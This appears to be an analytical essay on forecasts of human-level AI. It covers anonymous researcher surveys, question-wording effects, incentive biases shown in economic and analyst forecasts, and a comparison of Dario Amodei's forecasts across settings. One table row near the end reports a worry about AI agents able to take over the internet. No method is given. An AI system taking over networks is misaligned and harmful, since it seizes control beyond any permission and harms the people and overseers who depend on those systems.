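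The surveys of 2009 and 2011 faintly suggest that researchers give shorter timelines when others can see their answers. Respondents at AGI-09 answered on paper without anonymity and gave a median of 2040 for the Turing test. Those at the 2011 conference answered anonymously and gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence. Müller and Bostrom say that the two groups overlapped significantly, which makes differences in who responded a less likely explanation. But the questions differed, the surveys were two years apart, and the groups had only 21 and 35 respondents, so anonymity is just one of several possible explanations for the ten-year gap.

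## What AI researchers say in anonymous surveys, 2016 to 2026

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts began a series of surveys that comes much closer than the earlier ones to an anonymous poll of ordinary AI researchers. No employer, investor or journalist learns who predicted which date, so respondents have little reason to tailor their answers to an audience.

### How the survey works

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by Grace's team, invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they have ever said anything about the future. The 2016 and 2022 surveys invited people who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the 2023 survey reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.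 The 2022 survey received 738 replies, a rate of 17%. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander) gives 352 replies and a rate of 21% for the 2016 survey.

People with strong views about AI's future may be more likely to answer a survey about it. To limit this bias, the team paid respondents $50 in 2023 and told them beforehand only that the topic was "the future of AI progress". A pilot had shown that payment raised the response rate. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so committed believers and sceptics can't have made up much of the sample.

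The HLMI question comes in two forms, which the team assigns at random. Half the respondents give the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate the chance that person would give for any year. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%.

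This pooled forecast may differ from what a typical respondent thinks. If a fifth of respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2027 and everyone else gave it none, the pooled chance would be 10%. The 2023 survey's figure for 2027 was also 10%, so it might largely reflect the views of a minority with very short timelines.

| Pooled forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
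| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT. The researchers seem to have changed their minds. The new venues don't explain the jump, because in 2023 authors from those venues gave almost the same date as authors from the original two conferences.

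### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

The bottom half of the table shows forecasts of when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The first question was about every task instead. The two answers should have been nearly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Yet the 2023 forecast for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

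Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents to the occupation question had just considered four jobs, including surgeon, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to go. Picturing such a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Also, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have considered physical work only when the question mentioned jobs, or may have overlooked an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption, and given the year when employers would actually replace people.

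The pooled answers also give later dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers than for machines being able to do every task. These forecasts can't all be right, though no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, because different people answered the different questions.

Forecasts of HLMI depended heavily on the form of the question, even when the definition stayed the same. Respondents asked to give years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys found a gap in the same direction. The team assigned the forms at random, so the gap can't come from a difference in who answered.

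AI Impacts estimated that forecasts in public statements were less than a decade earlier than those in surveys. Changing the form of the question can move a forecast by more than that estimated difference, and changing "tasks" to "occupations" can move it several times as far.

Suppose a podcast host asks a researcher for the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, and a congressional committee asks the same researcher for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. If the researcher answers like the 2023 respondents did, they will give the host a date of 2040, and their answers to the committee will imply 2057. An outsider might conclude that the researcher was more cautious in front of Congress, when the 17-year gap came from how the question was asked.

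### Newer surveys

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for such forecasts at all. They argue that the 2023 survey treated its respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future and hid how uncertain and varied their views were. They ran their own survey to find out whether the public debate, which they think a few powerful voices dominate, represents the field. They collected the 4,260 responses in June and July 2024 but did not publish the results until March 2026.

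In one survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, but the survey did not define AGI or include any questions about dates. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named an existential risk such as human extinction, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation.

O'Donovan and colleagues present this as correcting the public emphasis on extreme risks. It is good evidence of what researchers worry about most but weak evidence of what they expect, since someone can think AGI will arrive in 2030 and still worry more about fraud. In the 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The two figures are compatible, because a person can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

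O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This result isn't a timeline either, since a respondent might expect somebody to find a better approach soon.

The organisers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk asked attendees when they expected AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Among the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036.

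That median is 14 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, but the two figures are hard to compare. The attendees had seen over two more years of progress, and their definition required machines to be able to do only 90% of jobs. The attendees were well informed, which makes their answers useful, but they had also chosen to work on the dangers of advanced AI, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

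The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, questions the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says they will run for three years. Early on, the institute asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which changed the meaning of the answers, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

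The two statements are different. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the average answer would be 23%, but the experts would all think it impossible for most of the panel to choose it.

### Industry and academia

Comparing company employees with academics in the same survey is a useful test of incentives, because both groups answer the same questions with the same privacy. If employees' private forecasts are much like academics', then general beliefs within industry don't explain why their companies make bolder statements.

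Grace and colleagues looked up where samples of respondents and non-respondents worked, along with their gender, region, seniority and citations. They found that most of these characteristics had no statistically significant association with when people expected HLMI or how good they expected it to be. The exception they report for timing is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, a larger difference than AI Impacts' estimate of the venue gap. Grace and colleagues don't give separate HLMI dates for industry and academia, so a modest difference between the two could still exist.

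Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful than academics that HLMI would be good for humanity. They gave a median probability of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics, and both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad one.

Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but this probably has little effect on the overall date. If a quarter of non-respondents worked in industry, about 15% of respondents would have. If industry researchers also expected HLMI ten years sooner than academics did, their underrepresentation would make the average date less than a year too late.

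The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP surveys also found only small differences between computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy experts. But surveys of small groups can miss moderate differences. The second survey had 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). If individual answers typically varied by 25 percentage points around their average, the averages of two groups that size could differ by up to nine points by chance.

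O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7% compared with 4%), perhaps because they see more of it at work. This is a reason not to assume that staff privately share a chief executive's public optimism.

Founders may answer differently from researchers. *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey*, a news report, describes an anonymous poll of more than 300 people at an AI conference, mainly company founders and investors. Respondents predicted when an expert committee would declare, under an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, that AGI had arrived. The most common answer was 2030.

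Founders can't win over investors with anonymous answers, so the poll suggests that many founders sincerely expect AGI soon, as the heads of the largest AI companies say in public. It doesn't show whether they believed this before starting their companies or came to believe it while pitching them. The most popular answer may have received only a small share of the votes.

Together, these results suggest that working in industry makes little difference to a researcher's private timeline, but they are weaker evidence about the people whose forecasts reach the newspapers. The 2023 survey covered researchers who had published papers, so it would have missed most executives and researchers whose employers keep their work secret.

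### Which tasks came early and which came late

Anonymity removes a reason for researchers to distort their forecasts, but it doesn't make them better at forecasting. In the surveys, researchers also predict when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check how accurate their anonymous forecasts are.

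Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 forecasts as things stood in 2023, using the median respondent's date for a 50% chance.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
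| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 respondents did well, with no overall bias toward early or late dates. By Alexander's count, they dated six tasks too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents did badly, as AI accomplished nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later. They had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, could do five tasks that they had expected to be four to ten years away.

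Respondents also predicted things that had already happened. An AI program beat leading poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the median respondent expected this to happen in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the listed tasks were all still unsolved. Many probably also knew little about progress outside their own specialism, since a researcher who works on robot arms has little reason to follow poker.

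Alexander thinks many respondents weren't drawing on detailed knowledge. Someone who thinks a problem is hard but not hopeless may choose a number of years that sounds about right, and give the same number whenever asked, even in an anonymous survey with no audience to impress. If respondents had always done this, their predicted dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, rather than staying the same as they would have if respondents had kept to their original dates. The median shift was three years later, halfway between the two.

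Low effort is probably part of the explanation. The 2023 survey took a median of about 16 minutes and covered many topics besides timelines. About 200 of 2,752 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 60% chance of success within ten years but 40% within twenty. This is impossible because the twenty years include the first ten. The team removed these answers but couldn't detect careless ones that happened to be consistent. People who testify to a legislature or write an essay under their own name have a stronger reason to think before choosing a number, even if they also have more reason to skew it.

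It may be unfair to count some of these forecasts as misses. In the survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. No large laboratory had much reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so AI's failure to beat the best players by 2023 doesn't prove that the forecast was too early. This problem affects only tasks that AI hadn't done by the forecast date, because any task AI has done is feasible.

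### After the mathematics of 2026

Respondents in 2023 expected mathematics to be among the last things AI would master. Grace and colleagues report pooled forecasts of 22 years (2045) for AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals, and 27 years (2050) for it to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human help. In 2016, the median respondent expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 2066.

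In October 2026 OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, using an argument that one of its models found. AI therefore reached the open-problem milestone only three years after the forecast was made, about 24 years earlier than predicted. The forecast for publishable theorems also looks far too late, although that task strictly requires AI to think of the theorems as well as prove them.

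Respondents misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks as well as the dates. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems. Among the tasks that Alexander graded, the order that the 2022 respondents predicted barely correlated with the actual order (between 0.1 and 0.2).

These results weaken the common argument that public forecasters must be exaggerating if they name a much earlier date than the survey median, because the median can be too late by decades. They don't settle when HLMI will arrive, because machines could excel at mathematics and still lack other skills. The 2023 respondents, for example, expected it to be 17 years before machines could wire a house.

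### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasts about the distant future take a long time to check, so at the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a newsletter, asked people to predict where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Most respondents had come through the newsletter or the social network X, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but they were not a sample of AI researchers.

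| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
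| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were mostly good, though the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the top score to 24% around the time people were answering. Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey gave them a starting figure that was several months old, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

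These respondents were about as optimistic about AI progress as any large group of forecasters, but they expected AI companies to earn about half of what they actually earned. For the same year, they also expected far more public concern than there was, and some had predicted that job losses would cause it.

Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group forecast faster progress on the tests, but the second group was slightly more accurate overall, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy over one year therefore gives little guidance on whose date for HLMI to believe.

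## What economics, finance and medicine show about forecasters' incentives

Most predictions of AGI can't be scored yet, and outsiders rarely know what a forecaster gained by giving a bold date. Economists and stock analysts are easier to study because they forecast the same quantities every year, the outcomes are known soon afterward, and it is fairly clear how their employers make money.

### A forecaster who wants to be the only one right

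In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assume that economic forecasters serve two kinds of customer. Heavy users watch each forecaster's record closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. A forecaster's employer therefore pays partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity of being right when others are wrong.

Suppose eight economists all believe, correctly, that growth next year will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. Each loses $10,000 in pay for an error of one percentage point and $40,000 for an error of two. Those who name the right figure share publicity worth $60,000.

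Suppose eight economists compete for a prize that is split among those whose forecasts are right. The most accurate forecast is 2%, but if the other seven all give it, an economist who says 3% wins the whole prize when she is right. She is right only a quarter of the time, and her expected penalty is higher, but she still does better than she would by saying what she believes.

| Forecast | Expected publicity | Expected penalty | Net effect on pay |
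|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, when all eight say 2% | $3,750 | $5,000 | −$1,250 |
| 3%, when the other seven say 2% | $15,000 | $15,000 | 0 |
| 2%, when six say 2%, one says 1% and one says 3% | $5,000 | $5,000 | 0 |
| 3%, when someone else already says 3% | $7,500 | $15,000 | −$7,500 |

A second economist gains by moving to 1% for the same reason. After that nobody gains by moving, so six economists say 2%, one says 1% and one says 3%. A reader would think they disagree about growth, although all eight hold the same belief. If employers stopped penalising errors altogether, two economists would say 1%, four would say 2% and two would say 3%, in proportion to the true chance of each growth rate.

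The average forecast is still 2% because the two outliers cancel out, but this depends on newspapers publicizing correct outliers on both sides. If they ignored economists who correctly predicted slow growth, only the move to 3% would be rewarded, and the average would rise to 2.125%.

### Economists who work for themselves

The model implies that forecasters whose employers most want publicity will stray furthest from the average forecast. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who sell their own advice, differed from the average forecast by a mean of 0.82 percentage points. Industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, differed by only 0.37 points. The type of employer was almost unrelated to whether a forecast was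 too high or too low.

These figures don't prove that anyone skewed a forecast, since people with unusual views may be more likely to start their own firms. Studies that follow individuals can provide better evidence. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) found that economists made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established. *The Numbers Game* (University of Chicago Magazine, 1996) reports that the study used *Business Week*'s year-end forecasts by 118 economists from 1971 to 1992, and that growth forecasts moved 0.22 points further from the average with each extra decade of experience. It adds that economists who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, and that most of the effect came from 11 people who founded firms bearing their own names. That looks like a response to incentives, though some of the 11 may have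 founded firms because they had become more confident in unusual views.

*Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) examined a *Wall Street Journal* panel that published forecasters' names and employers beside their predictions. Between 1982 and 2002, forecasters whose firms bore their names made interest-rate forecasts that were 0.13 to 0.22 points further from the average than other panellists' forecasts. But when Mitchell and Pearce controlled for lasting differences between individuals, the effects of employment were no longer statistically significant. Few panellists changed jobs, so the data can't clearly separate a forecaster's own boldness from the effect of a job that rewards it.

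### When reputation favours the consensus

A forecaster who wants to look well informed may have the opposite incentive, as Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. Suppose the consensus is 2% growth and an economist's own research points to 4%. If she trusts both equally, her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who know the consensus can infer from her forecast that her research pointed to 4%.

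Suppose a forecaster's research points to 4% growth, but she expects about 3% because the consensus is lower. Her research will then probably turn out to be a point too high. If she announces 2.5% instead of 3%, her clients will infer that her research pointed to 3%, and she will probably look better informed than she is. Once clients expect her to shade her forecasts this way, they can trust her to tell them whether her research points above or below the consensus, but not by how much.

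Marinovic and colleagues combined the concern for reputation with the wish to be the only one right. Forecasters exaggerate if they care more about being the only one right, play safe if they care more about reputation, and are honest only if the two motives balance exactly. The researchers Scott Alexander had heard from, who kept quiet about short timelines for fear of looking like alarmists, were under reputational pressure.

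The evidence on careers is also mixed. Mitchell and Pearce found the opposite of Lamont's result: panellists moved slightly closer to the average the longer they served, by about 0.04 points over ten years for interest rates. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark, 1997) also contradicted Lamont, using a survey that doesn't reveal who made each forecast. But *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya, 2007) found that 26 years of growth forecasts fitted the publicity explanation.

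Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters were further apart than those in a named survey. This is the opposite of what we would expect if named forecasters exaggerate their differences to win attention. Perhaps anonymity frees people from pressure to conform. But industry experts say that forecasters often send anonymous surveys the same figures they have already prepared for publication, because changing them is extra work and brings no reward.

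Anonymous surveys may therefore not record private beliefs. This probably matters little for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, because few of them had thought much about when HLMI would arrive, let alone published a date. It matters more for the anonymous poll of founders and investors, because a founder who has given investors the same date for two years may repeat it in the poll.

### Analysts whose banks sell the shares

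Publicity and reputation affect how far a forecast is from the average, but a financial interest in good news should make forecasts more optimistic. Stock analysts often have such an interest. An investment bank that takes a company public (its underwriter) earns fees from the company and also employs analysts who advise investors on whether to buy the shares.

Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. US rules kept underwriters from commenting on a company's value for 25 days after it went public. In the following month, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares that the underwriters' analysts recommended had typically fallen over the previous 30 days, while those that other analysts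 recommended had risen. This suggests that underwriters were trying to support their clients' share prices.

The underwriters' optimism was not justified, even though they had examined these companies closely before the sale. Over the two years from the first sale, shares recommended by their own underwriters did more than 50 percentage points worse than shares recommended by other firms. This was not simply because underwriters were worse at picking shares. At 12 of the 14 brokerages compared, recommendations of other banks' clients did better on average than recommendations of the brokerage's own clients. Investors seem to have trusted underwriters' recommendations less than others, but still too much. Share prices rose 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst recommended buying, compared with 4.4% for other analysts.

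The heads of AI companies are in a similar position, with better information than outsiders and a stake in good news. In a version of their model that rewards optimism, Marinovic and colleagues found that bias grows as the forecaster's private information improves and shrinks as public information improves. Inside knowledge therefore doesn't protect against bias, though it can still make a forecast more accurate overall. Company leaders' recent record on AI is also a reason not to treat them like underwriters without further evidence.

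Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, proposed a way to tell sincere optimism from strategic distortion. They found that small traders follow analysts' recommendations but not their earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should therefore be too optimistic in both, while one who wants to attract small traders needs to inflate only the recommendation.

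Lin and McNichols (1998) found that underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and long-term growth forecasts than other analysts, but their near-term earnings forecasts were no different. Readers can check an earnings forecast against the company's results within months, whereas a "buy" recommendation has no deadline. By analogy, a chief executive's forecast of next year's score on a named test deserves more trust than the same person's prediction of when AGI will arrive.

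A study by Lin, *Anonymous Forecasts*, also suggests that incentives affect what analysts publish. It used a sudden change at Thomson Reuters, a financial data company, that made some analysts anonymous. Their earnings forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate than those of analysts who were still named. The effect was stronger for analysts whom readers couldn't easily identify in other ways, which makes it more likely that anonymity was the cause.

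Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng, in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, studied a randomly assigned change in how quickly and cheaply investors could read companies' official filings. Analysts responded with less optimistic, less bold and more accurate forecasts. Selection can't easily explain the result, given the random assignment, so the study is unusually strong evidence that forecasters restrain themselves when their audience can check what they say.

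### Medical research in papers and press releases

A study in medicine compared the same findings in two venues, scientific papers and press releases. Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University and colleagues published it in the *BMJ* in 2014. They examined 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011, and compared each one with the scientific paper it described and with the resulting news stories.

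About 40% of the releases gave readers more direct advice than the paper did. About a third made a stronger claim about cause and effect, such as that a food prevents a disease when the paper had found only that people who eat it get the disease less often. Among releases on animal research, 36% drew a stronger conclusion about humans than the paper had.

When a university press release exaggerated its advice, 58% of the news stories did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the material that universities had sent to reporters, who often get the blame for hype about science. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news.

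Exaggerated releases were no more likely than others to get news coverage. This counts against the idea that people exaggerate because it attracts coverage, although press officers may believe that it does. The study also measured exaggeration against the paper, not against the truth, and authors may have been overly cautious in the paper because reviewers punish overstatement. Similarly, an AI researcher who gives a date in an interview but not in a paper may be responding to reviewers as much as to the interviewer.

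### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over roughly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts the media consulted most were less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues, largely because they were more overconfident. Lamont found that economists also became less accurate as they became more established.

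Journalists like a confident guest with a simple story, so overconfident people may become famous more easily. Neither result therefore shows that fame ruins a forecaster's judgment. The University of Chicago Magazine quotes Lamont as saying that a bad forecaster can still be "a very popular guy", because some customers are paying for the story that comes with the forecast.

Fame can also come from luck. Laster and colleagues compared 38 firms' forecasts with the average forecast in two periods of about ten years. Four firms beat the average in the first period and ten in the second, but none did so in both. If the winners in each period had been random, there would have been no overlap about 28% of the time, so the result is consistent with no firm having lasting skill. Only one firm beat the average over the whole period.

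People who correctly expected rapid AI progress in the early 2020s have since gained a large audience. Some of them had good reasons, which can be checked. But with hundreds of forecasters predicting different dates, a few would have looked prescient whatever happened.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies compete for staff, customers and investors, and they benefit from publicity at least as much as a small economics consultancy does. In both AI and economics, the press also treats accurate and inaccurate forecasts unequally. Laster and colleagues note that newspapers running forecasting contests celebrate the winner and avoid drawing attention to the worst entries so that firms will keep taking part.

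Economic forecasters and AI researchers face different penalties for error. The St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters’ Past Performance and the 2025 Economic Outlook* scored the Blue Chip panel's growth forecasts for every year from 1993 to 2024 and found that the average forecast missed by about one percentage point. An economist gets a score like this every year, while someone who predicts AGI in ten years may get only one or two in a career and can dispute them because AGI has no agreed definition.

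In the example of the eight economists, moving from 2% to 3% raised the expected penalty by $10,000. If the penalty came ten years later and the economist cared about it only a fifth as much, the move would cost her the equivalent of $2,000. But the prize for being right would also come ten years later, so delay alone doesn't favour bold forecasts.

Bold forecasts have an advantage when publicity is immediate. Laster and colleagues call this the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the card index where journalists look up someone reliably gloomy or cheerful. Such forecasters get attention whether or not their forecasts come true. Someone who says AGI is two years away, or a well-known sceptic who says it will never come, can be in the news tomorrow. Journalists are less likely to call someone who expects it in 25 years, give or take 15.

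Stock analysts provide some evidence on the incentives for longer-range forecasts. According to *Long-Horizon Forecasts* (2024), only about 15% of analysts publish earnings forecasts for three years ahead, and these are 40% to 50% less accurate than their other forecasts. Analysts at brokerages that depend more on publicity were about 50% more likely to publish three-year forecasts. At those brokerages, analysts who published them were less likely to lose their jobs, but also less likely to move to a top firm. So errors still hurt analysts' careers at three years, but they can't do so until the results arrive, and most AGI forecasts look more than three years ahead.

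The pull towards the consensus probably carries over to AI too, but the consensus differs between groups of researchers. A university researcher who predicts AGI in five years may look reckless to colleagues who expect it in thirty. At a company where most people expect AGI within three years, five years is the cautious answer, and an employee who privately thinks fifteen might say five to avoid seeming out of touch.

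## Dario Amodei's forecasts in podcasts, essays and speeches

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a good choice for comparing one person's forecasts across settings because he has given dated predictions to many different audiences and carefully defined the main development he is forecasting.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei for two hours in August 2023 (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*) and again in early 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). In March 2025 Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, to about 150 people in the hall and 350 online (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He has also published long essays on his own website, where nobody could interrupt him, including *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), *The Adolescence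 of Technology* (January 2026) and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026).

The wording of one of Amodei's forecasts comes from a yearly list of AI predictions by Jessica Taylor, who wrote *The AI Timelines Scam* and posts as jessicata. The list doesn't include the setting, but the wording matches what Amodei told interviewers at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025.

| Date and setting | What he forecast | How sure he was | Horizon | Anthropic's fundraising |
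|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023, podcast | AI that seems like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's talk | It "could happen" | 2 to 3 years (2025 to 2026) | Amazon announced up to $4 billion the next month |
| October 2024, essay | "Powerful AI" | It "could come" then, or take "much longer" | At least 1 year (2026 or later) | Amazon announced another $4 billion the next month |
| January 2025, Davos | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | "Quite likely" | 2 to 3 years (2027 to 2028) | Reportedly in talks with investors |
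| February 2025, written statement after a summit in Paris | AI like a new country of highly intelligent people | "Possibly" by 2026 or 2027, "almost certainly" by 2030 | 1 to 5 years | Same talks |
| March 2025, think tank | AI writing 90% of the code | "I think" | 3 to 6 months (by September 2025) | Had announced $3.5 billion a week earlier |
| March 2025, think tank | AI as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work | 70% to 80% | 2 to 4 years (2027 to 2029) | As above |
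| January 2026, essay | Powerful AI, with the 2024 definition | A "decent chance" | 1 to 2 years (2027 to 2028) | Raising money |
| Early 2026, podcast | The same | About 50%, and 90% within ten years | 1 to 3 years (2027 to 2029) | Announced $30 billion in February |
| September 2026, essay | A swarm of AI agents able to take over the internet | "My worry" | 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027) | Preparing to sell shares to the public |

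### Whether the date moves

Amodei dislikes the term AGI, so in 2024 he defined "powerful AI" instead. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer in every way a remote worker can and spend days or weeks on a task without supervision. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He copied the definition almost word for word into the January 2026 essay, so at least those two forecasts are about the same thing.

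Amodei's predicted date hardly moved from January 2025 to early 2026. He gave a range of two to three years at Davos in January 2025 and one to two years in his January 2026 essay, and both mean January 2027 to January 2028. His wider ranges, two to four years in March 2025 and one to three years in early 2026, both run from early 2027 to early 2029. His horizon shrank by about a year over that year, as one would expect from somebody with a particular date in mind.

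Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI has slipped. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come "as early as 2026". In January 2026 he wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", which puts the earliest date at about January 2027, and he presented this as repeating the earlier essay. Both times he allowed for a much longer wait, so this isn't a failed prediction, but anyone who remembered only the earliest date would have seen it move later.

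Amodei himself remembered the 2024 forecast as bolder than it was, turning "could" into "will" as journalists often do. He told Patel in 2026 that he had written in the essay that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", but the essay gave 2026 only as the earliest possibility. He did add that this was a hunch and that he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two.

Amodei's predicted dates for medicine also stayed the same. His 2024 essay described what AI might achieve, starting with biology and health, in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrived, which meant 2031 to 2036 if it arrived in 2026. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which again means 2031 to 2036. This suggests that the five to ten years have already begun, but earlier in 2026 his hunch was that powerful AI would arrive between 2027 and 2029.

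The setting seems to affect how precisely Amodei describes his uncertainty more than it affects his dates. In the January 2026 essay he gave powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving within one or two years, which readers could have taken to mean anything from 20% to 70%. A few weeks later Patel asked why he thought it was one year away and not ten, and kept pressing him for specifics. Amodei then said that one to two years, or maybe one to three, was "more like a 50/50 thing".

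The clearest difference in dates came in March 2025. Anthropic told the US government in writing that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, while Amodei told a live audience at a think tank that it would take two, three or maybe four years. The company's formal document therefore gave an earlier forecast than its chief executive did in person, the opposite of what people usually expect. The difference may not mean much, since he was speaking off the cuff and the two ranges nearly touch.

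### The argument over 2023 and 2025

In April 2025, two people on an effective altruism forum argued about Amodei's consistency. One pointed out that in August 2023 he had predicted something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years, and that twenty months later he was still saying two to three years. The critic called this suspicious and compared it to Elon Musk's repeated promises of self-driving cars.

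Another person replied to the critic by quoting the 2023 transcript and saying that Amodei's 2023 and 2025 forecasts had different targets. In 2023 he was describing a system that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, while by 2025 he was describing one that could do original research and other serious intellectual work. He had also hedged both times. The critic accepted that the statements didn't obviously contradict each other, but thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past. The critic also saw little difference between "well educated" and "highly intelligent", and had never seen Amodei explain how they differed.

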